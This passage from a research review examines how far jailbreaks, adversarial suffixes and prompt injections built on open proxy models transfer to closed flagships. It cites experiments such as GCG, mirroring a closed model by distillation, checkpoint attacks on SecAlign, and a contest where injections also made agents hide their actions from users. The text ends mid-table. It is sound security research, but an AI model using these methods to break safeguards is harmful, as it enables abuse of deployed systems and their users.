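An image optimized against eight near-copies of a target together worked almost as well on the target as on those eight models. The two-stage model was again the exception. Shared starting weights were not enough by themselves for the attack to transfer, and a moderate amount of further training removed most of their benefit. If the same holds for flagships, image jailbreaks would transfer only from a sibling with nearly the same training history. The open and hosted versions of Muse Spark 1.2 might be that similar, but Gemma and Gemini almost certainly are not.

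Later work limits this result to image attacks. Gupta and colleagues got text attacks to transfer between open models from the same collection that Schaeffer's group had mainly attacked with images. Sharing an image component seemed to make no difference to the text attacks, which is unsurprising since the models received no images. The 2024 failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a sibling model helps with text attacks. Gupta's group also made image jailbreaks that transferred, but only between models whose internal representations of images were closely aligned. Schaeffer's group had not claimed that transferable image jailbreaks were impossible.

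### Ranking image classifiers by transfer

Research on image classifiers has gone furthest in separating the kinds of relatedness. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used transfer itself as a measure of how similar two networks are. For networks A and B, they took pictures that both label correctly, altered each picture to fool A, and recorded the percentage that B then mislabelled. They did the same in the other direction, averaged the two percentages and took the natural logarithm:

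S(A, B) = ln[(e_A→B + e_B→A) / 2]

Here e_A→B is the percentage of attacks built on A that fool B. Perfect transfer gives a score of ln 100, about 4.6. They computed the score for all 2,346 pairs among 69 networks. All the networks were trained on ImageNet without extra data and classified 79% to 83% of its test images correctly, so none was a much better proxy simply because it was more capable.

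They also trained two designs repeatedly under different conditions. The differences between networks accumulate down the table below. Networks trained by different methods also had different starting weights and settings. Networks of different architectures differed in those too, and partly in training method. The approximate success rates were calculated by reversing the logarithm.

| Main difference between the two networks | ResNet-50: score | Approximate success | ViT-S: score | Approximate success |
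|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 | 69% | 4.21 | 67% |
| Settings such as learning rate | 4.05 | 57% | 4.22 | 68% |
| Training method | 3.27 | 26% | 3.44 | 31% |
| Architecture (average over the 69 networks) | 2.73 | 15% | 2.73 | 15% |

Hwang's group found that attacks transferred more than four times as often between networks of the same design and training method as between networks of different designs. Liu and colleagues had seen no such advantage among their ResNets, but they tested five networks on 100 photographs, while Hwang's group used 5,000 pictures for each pair of networks. The most important part of the design was its basic type, such as convolutional network or transformer (the design that nearly all chat models use), but how the first layer takes in the picture also mattered.

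Hwang's group found that changing a model's starting weights made almost no difference to transfer, whereas Schaeffer's group found transfer only between models with the same starting weights. The two results fit the distinction that Gupta and colleagues drew between attacks on the input, which Hwang's group studied, and attacks on internal representations.

Hwang's ranking does not apply directly to language models. Nearly all chat models are transformers, so architecture, the biggest difference in the study, varies little between companies. Training method came second, and a developer's open and closed models could well be trained more like each other than like a competitor's. But the study used untargeted attacks, which are easier than targeted ones. Its score also averages transfer in both directions, so it does not show whether attacks transfer well from model A to model B but badly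 from B to A. The study also left out networks trained by distillation, the method Meta used for Muse Glimmer.

### Models with the same kind of defence

Models can also be related by how their developers protected them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) compares image systems with two kinds of defence. Adversarial training exposes a classifier to altered pictures while it learns. Purification cleans a picture before it reaches the classifier, by blurring, compression or regeneration with a diffusion model (a kind of image generator). The paper tests every attack on 500 pictures that all the systems classified correctly beforehand, and limits the change in each colour value to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

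The clearest comparison has a single target, a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training. The attack method is the same in every row.

| Proxy | Same architecture as target | Adversarial training | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Yes | No | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | No | Yes | 6.8% |
| Swin-B | No | Yes | 7.0% |
| ViT-B | No | Yes | 7.4% |
| The target itself | Yes | Yes | 32.2% |

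Every row has the same target, so the differences between rows cannot come from how hard the target is to attack. Three proxies that shared the target's kind of defence but not its architecture were more than fifteen times as effective as a proxy with its exact architecture, which was nearly useless. This qualifies Hwang's ranking, in which architecture mattered most, because Hwang's main comparison did not include adversarially trained networks.

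The group found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. They kept the language model fixed and varied only the component that processes the image. Attacks built with the ordinary component succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against three hardened versions of the same design. Attacks built with one hardened version succeeded against the others 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, a large fraction of the 12.8% to 13.8% achieved by an attacker with the target's own weights.

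Purifiers had the most in common. Ordinary attacks, built on the classifier alone, beat eight purifiers 16% of the time on average, while attacks built through a different diffusion purifier beat them 79% of the time. Wang's group reports 80.4%, which also counts the classifier without a purifier. These conditions favoured the attacker, who had the exact classifier and lacked only the purifier. Even so, success depended heavily on the choice of proxy. Attacks built through simple blurring filters succeeded only 7% to 11% of the time against three of the strongest purifiers.

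The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is stronger than some of its results support. Transfer between adversarially trained classifiers averaged only 5.8%. This finding is at most suggestive for language models, because the study did not test refusal training or resistance to injected instructions. Still, it is a reason to consider how a developer trained its models to resist attacks before considering their architecture. By that standard, gpt-oss and o4-mini are more closely related than two models that share only an architecture.

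Wang and colleagues also showed how easily a lenient test can exaggerate transfer. Their best method for transferring attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other architectures 14.3% of the time with small changes to the image and 71.9% of the time with changes four times as large. Even with the larger changes, it succeeded 11.7% of the time when it had to produce one particular wrong label. A large enough change damages the image for any classifier, so the resulting errors do not show that two classifiers share a weakness.

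### Hard targets and hard proxies

In Hofer's table, every related target is an open model and every unrelated target is a closed commercial one. Developers have often trained closed models more heavily than open ones to resist attacks, and an attack can fail on a well-defended model whichever proxy it came from. Low transfer to GPT-5 could therefore mean that GPT-5 is unlike Qwen, or that GPT-5 is hard to attack.

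There is good evidence for the second explanation. Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, letting the search learn from GPT-5's own responses, and still succeeded only 4.5% to 4.7% of the time. Injections that posed as someone with authority to override the user often worked on Qwen3-4B, but GPT-5 mostly ignored them. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 passed for an ordinary part of the user's task. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user a question before acting, which stopped many attacks.

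*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment on targets of varying difficulty. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with hidden instructions. In most scenarios, the attack also had to make the model conceal its actions from the user. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. People wrote these attacks, so the results concern transfer in general, not gradient search.

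Success in the rerun ranged from 2.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B. It depended heavily on which model the attack had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in their purifiers, where attacks built through a strong defence worked on weak ones but not the reverse. An open sibling that is much easier to break than its flagship may therefore be a poor proxy, because the attacker stops searching after finding simple attacks that the flagship resists.

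The contest results also weakly suggest a family effect. Apart from attacks developed against Opus 4.5 itself, only those developed against Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the same company, succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time. Attacks developed against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4 succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. But Sonnet 4.5 was also the second hardest model to attack in the contest, so attacks that worked on it should have transferred well regardless of family. Attacks developed against Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model that was somewhat easier to break, did not exceed 10%. Sharing a developer was evidently not enough to produce a high transfer rate, and the results don't establish whether it helped.

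Models from the same developer can also differ in how easily they are attacked. Of the rerun attacks, 45% succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. All these figures are rough. Contestants could reuse a technique from one model on the next, which inflates transfer, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model, though many attacks failed when repeated even on the model they had first beaten. Developers also switched off external safeguards at the organisers' request.

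### A control for the target's difficulty

Wang and colleagues deal with differences in difficulty by dividing. Their normalised transfer rate is the success of the transferred attack divided by the success of an attack built on the target itself:

normalised transfer = success of attacks from the proxy / success of attacks built on the target

By this measure, the ordinary ResNet-50 achieved 0.4/32.2, about 1%, of what was possible against the adversarially trained one, and the ViT-B proxy achieved 7.4/32.2, or 23%. An outsider cannot build gradient attacks on a closed model, but can use the best direct black-box attack as the denominator. For GPT-5, Hofer's figures give less than 2% divided by 4.7%, so transferred injections may have achieved between none and about 43% of what direct attack did. That is much better for the attacker than the fall from 47.5% to under 2% suggests.

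Hofer and colleagues did not attack Qwen3-32B directly, so a comparable figure for it requires a guess. If TAP worked as well on it as on Qwen3-4B, the universal injections reached 36.0/45.2, or about 80%, of TAP's success rate. The family advantage would then be at least a factor of 1.9, compared with at least 18 from the raw rates. This calculation is rough because the numerators come from GCG on 20 chosen combinations and the denominators from TAP on all 80.

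Normalising by division does not correct for every difference between models. If simple attacks break weak models but only subtle ones break strong models, attacks built on a weak proxy will transfer poorly to a strong target even after normalising. A better control keeps the target fixed and changes the proxy, as in the ResNet-50 comparison. For closed models, that means measuring the effect of relatedness on one flagship, using a sibling and an unrelated proxy that are equally capable and equally hard to break.

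Two proxies are never perfectly matched, but adding a second flagship can correct for that. Suppose researchers built attacks on Gemma and on an open Qwen model and tried each set on Gemini and on Qwen3-Max. The figures here are invented:

| Proxy | Success on Gemini | Success on Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9% | 12% |
| Open Qwen | 5% | 18% |

Gemma does better on Qwen3-Max than on Gemini, which looks like evidence against a family effect. But Qwen3-Max may simply be the easier target. Assume that each rate is the product of three factors: how strong the proxy's attacks are, how vulnerable the target is, and a factor r that applies only when the two share a maker. Multiplying the two related rates and dividing by the product of the two unrelated ones cancels everything except r, which appears twice:

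r² = (9 × 18) / (5 × 12) = 2.7, so r ≈ 1.6

Sharing a maker would then multiply success by about 1.6, assuming that it helps both companies' pairs equally. If r were near 1, the advantage of relatives in a table like Hofer's would be due to their weaker defences. Such an experiment needs many attacks, since attacks on closed models rarely succeed. Reliably distinguishing a 9% success rate from a 5% one on a single target takes somewhat more than 600 independent attacks per proxy, and repeated runs of the same injection are not independent. Hofer's transfer test had 20 combinations of task and goal.

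## Experiments that make a proxy more like its target

Researchers can train one proxy to resemble the target and see whether the same attack method then transfers better, instead of looking for two matched proxies. But the training can also make the proxy easier to attack, and not every study rules that out.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, first needed a number for how alike two models are. Comparing internal states directly doesn't work, because one model may represent a prompt as 1,024 numbers and another as 8,192. They instead compared which prompts each model treats as similar. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the internal states about four-fifths of the way through the network. For each instruction, they then found the 100 others with the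 closest internal states and treated each of these as a link. The similarity of two models is

m = (links found in both models) / (links found in at least one model)

Here is an invented example with five instructions and one link each:

| Instruction | Closest in model A | Closest in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Apple pie recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Bread recipe | Apple pie recipe | Apple pie recipe |
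| Write a loop in Python | Sort a list in Python | Sort a list in Python |
| Sort a list in Python | Write a loop in Python | Write a loop in Python |
| Poem about rain | Apple pie recipe | Write a loop in Python |

Four links appear in both models and six appear in at least one, so m = 4/6, or about 0.67.

The measure ignores rotation and rescaling of a model's internal representations. Two networks like those in Gupta's proof, which produce the same outputs from differently arranged representations, can therefore count as identical. That suits text attacks but would be misleading for attacks on internal states.

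### Similarity and known jailbreaks

Angell's group tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 inputs. Every model answered every input ten times, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. The *strength* of an input on a model is the mean score of that model's ten answers. An input succeeds on a target if at least one of the target's ten answers scores 0.5 or more.

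The area under the ROC curve measured how well strength on the proxy predicted success on the target for each of the 380 proxy-target pairs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input that worked on the target was stronger on the proxy than a randomly chosen input that failed on the target. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

No highly similar pair had a low value, and some dissimilar pairs had high values, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for good prediction. The relationship was tighter among the six models with at least 14 billion parameters, but these form only 15 distinct pairs, compared with 190 for all 20 models. Each pair counts once because the group averaged its two directions. The group also chose the depth at which to read internal states because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship might look weaker at a depth chosen in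 advance.

The statistic can be high even when most attacks don't transfer. Suppose 1,000 of the inputs break the proxy and only 10 break the target. If those 10 are the strongest on the proxy, the statistic is 1, even though 99% of the attacks that broke the proxy failed on the target. A similar proxy helps an attacker pick the inputs most likely to work, but how many work also depends on the target.

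The ten answers to a single input often varied widely, and for nearly one input in five, their scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A study that samples one answer per attack can therefore easily record a working jailbreak as a failure.

### Training a proxy on harmless answers

Similar models tend to have other things in common, so comparing existing models can't show that similarity causes attacks to transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore used distillation to make a proxy more similar to a target from a different family. They trained it on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. This kind of training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so they mixed in about 5,000 of the proxy's own refusals of such requests. They never sent the target a harmful request during this stage.

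With Gemma 2 27B as the target and Qwen2.5 14B as the proxy, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The share of links on which the two models agreed rose from about 44% to about 59%. In two other pairs, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as the targets, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the change came early in training.

To test transfer, the group first selected those of the 10,329 fixed inputs that were strong on the proxy and averaged their success on the target. This average rose after distillation in all three pairs, however they defined "strong". Neither the inputs nor the target had changed, so the inputs that broke the distilled proxy were more often ones that also broke the target. The group then used gradients to build new attacks on each proxy before and after distillation. The attacks built afterwards transferred better in every comparison.

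This is good evidence that making a proxy more similar to a target increases transfer, but it has gaps. The group presents the gains in charts and doesn't state their size. It reports no control in which the proxy learned from a third model's answers, which would show whether the gain came from resembling the target or just from the extra training. Transfer also didn't follow similarity closely during training, perhaps because the group measured similarity at only one depth. The experiment covered three pairs of models and one kind of new attack. All the models were open and handled only text, so the result doesn't show what would happen against a closed flagship with outside safeguards.

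Training a small Llama 3 model on answers from a larger one in the same family had almost no effect on their similarity, probably because small models in a family have often already learned from the larger ones or from the same data. An open sibling may therefore already resemble its closed flagship, while an attacker using an unrelated model would have to create that resemblance. But if training on harmless answers is enough to create it, the sibling offers less of an advantage to an attacker willing to do that training.

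### Mirroring a closed model

Mu, He and colleagues had already tried this on commercial models in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (2024). They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on 20,000 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini, almost all to harmless instructions. They then built jailbreaks on this "mirror", using either GCG or AutoDAN, and sent them to the OpenAI model. AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and improves them by repeated mutation and selection. They made three attempts per request and counted a success if any worked.

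The experiments used 50 requests from AdvBench, a common test set that includes some vague requests, and 60 from StrongREJECT, a newer set with more specific requests.

| Target | Method | AdvBench: before → after mirroring | StrongREJECT: before → after mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GCG | 0% → 92% | 0% → 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AutoDAN | 32% → 80% | 17% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | GCG | 0% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
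| GPT-4o mini | AutoDAN | 30% → 50% | 3% → 5% |

The rise from 0% to 92% overstates how much resemblance to the target helped. Before the training, GCG had not broken Llama 3 itself on any request, so there were no successful attacks to transfer. Afterwards, it broke the mirror on every request. The training had evidently made Llama 3 much easier to attack, a problem Angell's group tried to prevent by mixing in refusals.

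Mu and colleagues came close to running the missing control when they trained Llama 3 on Alpaca, the public dataset that supplied their harmless instructions. GCG attacks then transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50% of requests. This version seems to have used the dataset's original answers instead of the target's, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. If so, more than half of the gain didn't depend on copying GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, an earlier OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, so the control isn't clean.

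The starting model also mattered. Attacks built on four other models trained on the same 20,000 answers never transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although they broke those four models on at least 96% of requests. One of the four was Llama 3 8B without Meta's post-training, which suggests that post-training gave the successful proxy something that the harmless answers could not.

GPT-4o mini resisted nearly all the GCG attacks, and both targets are now old. The experiment therefore shows that mirroring can work against a weakly defended closed model, but it provides little evidence about current flagships.

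### From an open model to a private version of it

Many companies take an open model, train it further on their own data (*fine-tuning*) and sell access to the result. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) tested whether attacks built on the open model work on the private version. They made the private versions themselves by briefly fine-tuning several open chat models on five public datasets of general instructions, programming tasks and mathematics problems, so each private model certainly started from its open model's weights. The open models had already had safety training, and the fine-tuned ones still refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests.

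A new attack method builds on GCG by steering the search along directions in the proxy's internal states that distinguish attacks that transfer from attacks that don't. The matrix below gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests on which an attack broke both the proxy and a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B Chat. Each column is one of the five datasets used for fine-tuning.

| Proxy | Alpaca (general) | Dolly (general) | CodeAlpaca (programming) | CodeEvol (programming) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
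|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (the starting model) | 59 | 54 | 69 | 60 | 60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method broke Llama 3 8B on 89% of requests, Gemma on 95% and DeepSeek on all of them, so the gap isn't due to the other proxies being too hard to attack. Llama 2 13B is the most relevant comparison for siblings because it shares a maker and generation with the target's starting model, yet it was barely better as a proxy than models from other companies. In this experiment, sharing starting weights mattered far more than sharing a maker.

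The 54% to 69% figure is probably higher than an outsider would achieve. The search checks the target as it runs, stopping when an attack works on both the proxy and the target. The group also learned which attacks transfer by using fine-tuned models that appear to be the same ones it later attacked.

Ordinary GCG gives a cleaner estimate. I compare it here with GCG run directly on the private versions, averaging each figure over all five.

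| Starting model | GCG built on the starting model | GCG built on the private version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4% | 47.4% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 38.8% | 32% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 22.8% | 50.4% | 45% |
| Gemma 7B | 12.6% | 36.0% | 35% |

An attacker with only the open model was therefore between a third and a half as successful as one with the private weights. Longer fine-tuning might reduce this fraction further. Adding up to 2,000 refusal examples to one model's fine-tuning data lowered the new method's success rate from almost 60%, but never below 42%.

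Attacks on the weaker models didn't need a related proxy. PAIR, which uses one language model to repeatedly rewrite a request and needs no access to weights, succeeded on 67% of requests to the DeepSeek versions and 34% of requests to the Gemma versions. It never succeeded on the versions of either Llama model. The starting model's weights were most useful when the target was hard to break by other means.

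Keeping the starting model secret may not help much. Tan and colleagues cite tests that can identify it from a private model's replies more than 90% of the time.

### Training checkpoints as stepping stones

Developers save copies of a model during training, called *checkpoints*. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, used checkpoints to attack models trained to resist prompt injection. They attacked the earliest and weakest checkpoint first, then used each successful attack as the starting point for attacking the next checkpoint, until they reached the finished model. The idea is that neighbouring checkpoints are so alike that an attack on one needs only small changes to work on the next.

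Against SecAlign, a defence that trains models to prefer the user's instructions over injected ones, ordinary GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 prompts with Llama 3 8B. The checkpoint method reached up to 96%, depending on the model, and giving GCG the same number of steps barely helped. An attack counted as successful if the model began its reply with one particular word, which is much easier to achieve than making an assistant send someone's files.

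An outsider who lacks the developer's intermediate checkpoints can approximate them by blending the undefended and defended weights in varying proportions, if both are public. Attacks that used these blends succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts. An open sibling is therefore easier to attack when its developer also publishes the version from before safety training.

The group also found a single string that worked across many prompts on their defended Llama 3 8B, then tried it on Meta's own defended version of Llama 3.1 8B, where it succeeded 63.9% of the time. Strings from Mistral and Qwen proxies never worked on Meta's model, and neither did a string that ordinary GCG had produced on the related Llama proxy.

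In that last failure, ordinary GCG had not broken the defended proxy, so its relation to the target was no use until the attacker had a strong enough search. The zeros for Mistral and Qwen, which the group had also trained with SecAlign, suggest that a similar defence is not enough for transfer. In Wang's image experiments, however, a shared kind of defence mattered more than a shared architecture. The SecAlign results agree with Hofer's finding that prompt injections transfer better within a family, but here too every target was open.

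### An adaptation that stops transfer

Tan's models remained vulnerable after training unrelated to attacks. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models specifically to resist attacks that add a string of tokens, often gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. GCG is the standard example. They left the original weights unchanged and added a low-rank adaptation, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the weights' effect.

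The adaptation was trained to steer an attacker's search towards 100 rare strings chosen as traps. The search should then either get stuck on a string that doesn't work or find a working string that contains a trap, which the developer can recognise.

They applied this to Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. Attacks built on the original models worked on those models but never on the adapted ones, while some attacks built on an adapted model still worked on the original. Shared starting weights therefore don't guarantee transfer if the developer trains one of the models to prevent it. It is unclear how much of the failure to transfer is due to the traps, because the adaptation went through its training data 40 times, compared with once in Tan's fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't report a control with an equally long adaptation on harmless data.

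A developer could publish the original model and serve the adapted one, which would protect the hosted model from suffix attacks built on the published copy. Adapting the published model would do much less to protect other companies' models. Attacks built on the adapted Llama 3 8B succeeded on three closed models from Google and OpenAI 10.7% of the time on average, compared with 15.0% for attacks built on the original. For Qwen, the average was 10.3% for both versions.

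Running the adaptation takes about 16 megabytes of memory and adds no noticeable delay, though training it takes more resources for larger models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.7 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 4.2 for Vicuna. Scores on two other tests rose in some cases and fell in others.

The protection is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports an average attack success rate below 0.01%, but the rate in the results is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1%. That figure also excludes successful attacks that contained a trap. Of the 124 direct attacks on the adapted models that succeeded, 109 contained a trap. Across five attack methods, three models and 100 requests, the 124 successes are about 8% of attempts, compared with 53% without the defence. The difference of 7 percentage points between 8% and 1% counts as protection only if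 the developer checks incoming requests for traps, which is an external safeguard.

Du and colleagues also attacked one adapted model with full knowledge of the traps, and every attempt on 25 requests failed. With so few requests, the true success rate could be as high as 11%. The group seems to have trained and tested on the same collection of 100 harmful requests, which may also make the defence look stronger than it is. The method doesn't cover jailbreaks written in ordinary language without a step-by-step search, so an attacker could switch to those.

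### Relatives nobody planned

Outsiders can create relatives of a closed model by training an open model on the closed model's answers. Vicuna, trained on conversations with ChatGPT, is an early example. Open models can resemble a company's flagship even if the company never publishes weights.

Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own model, Muse Spark, and disclosed the relationship. An outsider who trains a model on a closed model's answers has no obligation to disclose their source, so the closed model's developer might not know that the related model exists.

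Usage monitoring that looks only for harmful requests is unlikely to catch an attacker who deliberately makes such a related model. Mu's group ran its preparatory queries through a jailbreak classifier, which flagged almost none of them. A developer would have to notice the volume or pattern of the queries.

It is much less certain that these relatives make good proxies. Vicuna was one of four starting models that gave Mu's group no successful transfers to GPT-3.5 Turbo, even after further training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. Angell's results are more encouraging for an attacker, but those proxies learned from a single known target. An outsider's model may have learned from several closed models and a great deal of other text, which would probably make it less like any one of them.

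When the outsider's starting model is also open, researchers could test this without training anything. They would build attacks on the versions from before and after it was trained on the closed model's answers, then try both sets on that closed model. If the later version's attacks transferred better, and their advantage was smaller on other closed models, the gain would probably come from the later version's resemblance to its target.

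## Attacks on closed models from unrelated open proxies

An open sibling is a special worry only if it helps an attacker more than another company's open model would. Text attacks developed on unrelated open models worked well against some closed models from 2023 but poorly against most later ones. Attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture still transfer well from unrelated open models to closed models from the summer of 2026.

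### The 2023 suffix experiments

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced GCG, the gradient search that many of the studies above used. The goal was to find a single string of tokens, a *suffix*, that an attacker could add to any harmful request. The search looked for a suffix that made a model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. To limit overfitting, the suffix also had to work on many requests and several models at once.

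The proxies were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, both open chat models. The group built two suffixes on the Vicuna models and a third on all four models, using 25 harmful requests. It then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests from AdvBench, a test set written for the paper. The table shows the percentage of those requests that each closed model answered.

| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
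|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request and a plain instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

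The last row has the figures that people usually quote. They are also the most favorable to the attacker, who gets up to four tries per request. (The paper's running text gives slightly higher figures for the OpenAI models, 87.9% and 53.6%.) Google's PaLM 2 was at a further disadvantage because the group sampled eight of its replies to each request and counted a success if any was harmful, but took only one reply from each of the other models.

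Transfer to the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while the loss on the proxies levelled off. This is the overfitting that the theory predicts. An attacker with no access to the target would not know when to stop the search.

Zou's group told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the results before publishing, and expected its examples to stop working. Later tests of the method on these companies' models may therefore reflect the companies' response to the paper as well as the method's effectiveness.

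### Was Vicuna a relative of the GPT models?

GPT-3.5 was the easiest of the five models to break. Zou and colleagues suggested this was because Vicuna, which was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, is partly a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. In research on images, attacks transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. If the same is true of text, the 2023 study did not use a wholly unrelated proxy.

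The table gives this idea some support. Suffixes built on Vicuna alone succeeded about 34% of the time on both OpenAI models, 2.6% on Claude 1 and never on Claude 2. PaLM 2's 31.7% is weaker evidence against the idea than it appears, because each request got eight tries and the rate for a single try could be as low as 5%.

OpenAI's models no longer stood out as more vulnerable once the search included Guanaco. The suffix built on all four proxies worked on 37.6% of requests to Claude 1 and 29.1% to GPT-4. This result fits the argument that relatedness matters most when an attack depends on the quirks of a narrow set of proxies. But the evidence is thin because it rests on one suffix, and a second run of the same search might have produced one that didn't work on Claude 1.

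GPT-3.5 may also just have been an easy target. One member of the group reworded the requests on which the suffixes had failed, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and GPT-3.5 then answered nearly all of them. Yet the attacks that Mu's group built on a Vicuna model never worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so even if the two models are related, attacks do not always transfer between them.

### The dispute over universal suffixes

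In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024, later retitled), Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed that such suffixes work on almost any model. They ran GCG on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. Some suffixes worked on MPT 7B Chat, and those built on Vicuna alone also worked on Guanaco 7B. The suffixes worked no more often than the request alone on Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B.

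Developers of the models that resisted the suffixes had used *preference optimisation*, which rewards a model for giving the replies that people or a grading model prefer. Most of the more vulnerable models had only been trained to imitate example replies. OpenChat 3.5 was an exception, since it often resisted the suffixes without preference optimisation.

The two papers measured different things, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

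| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | 388 that the search had not used | The 25 that the search had used, from a less repetitive selection |
| Judge | Mainly a check for stock refusals | Llama Guard, a safety classifier |
| Figure reported | Best suffix, or any suffix that works | Average of three suffixes, minus the rate with no attack |
| Open targets trained by preference optimisation | Few | Six of 13 |

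When Meade and colleagues copied the earlier procedure, including its judge, they got similar results on several open models and reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found little transfer to GPT-4, for which the last row of the earlier paper's table gives a 46.9% success rate. Part of that gap comes from how successes were counted, since taking only the better Vicuna suffix and subtracting the 8.0% of requests that GPT-4 answered without any attack reduces 46.9% to 26.5%. The stricter judge, luck in the search and changes that OpenAI made in the meantime could account for the rest, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

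Meade's group declined to draw conclusions from the closed models because a company can patch a model without announcing it, and outsiders don't know what filters or hidden instructions surround it. The objection is sound and applies to every figure for a closed model in this section. But an attacker doesn't care whether a suffix failed because of the weights or a filter, so the figures still measure what an attacker could have done on the day of the test.

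The two groups also meant different things by success. Meade's group called transfer unreliable if most runs of the search failed to find a good suffix, and inconsistent if a suffix failed on most other models. An attacker with a single target needs only one run to produce a suffix that works on that model. Meade's group did not deny that transferable suffixes exist. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, a later paper, treats transfer as well established and identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with it. Both positions can be right if suffixes transfer in some cases but not others.

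Meade found that suffixes built on Vicuna 7B had no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, even though the Vicuna models in these tests and Meta's Llama 2 Chat both began as the same pretrained Llama 2 weights. Tan's group got substantial transfer between models that shared starting weights, but their starting model had already been through safety training. An open model that shares only its pretraining with a flagship may therefore be a much worse proxy than one that also shares its safety training. Meade's suffixes also failed to transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, although those built on the 13B version had hardly worked on that model either, so there was little success to transfer.

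Meade's group also fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 2 model on the replies of Llama 2 7B Chat. The copy refused plainly worded harmful requests almost as reliably as the Chat model, answering 0.2% of them on average, while the Chat model answered none. But GCG broke the copy faster and more often than the Chat model. An attacker who trains a proxy on a flagship's answers may have the same problem, because a search that stops once it breaks the proxy can stop well before it finds a prompt that would break the flagship.

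### New attacks on old targets

GCG is no longer the strongest search of its kind. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the search objective in *TAO-Attack*. The search first steers away from suffixes that make the model agree and then refuse, and later from suffixes that make it appear to comply but write something harmless. They built one suffix with each of three methods on Vicuna 7B and tested all three on four closed models.

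| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
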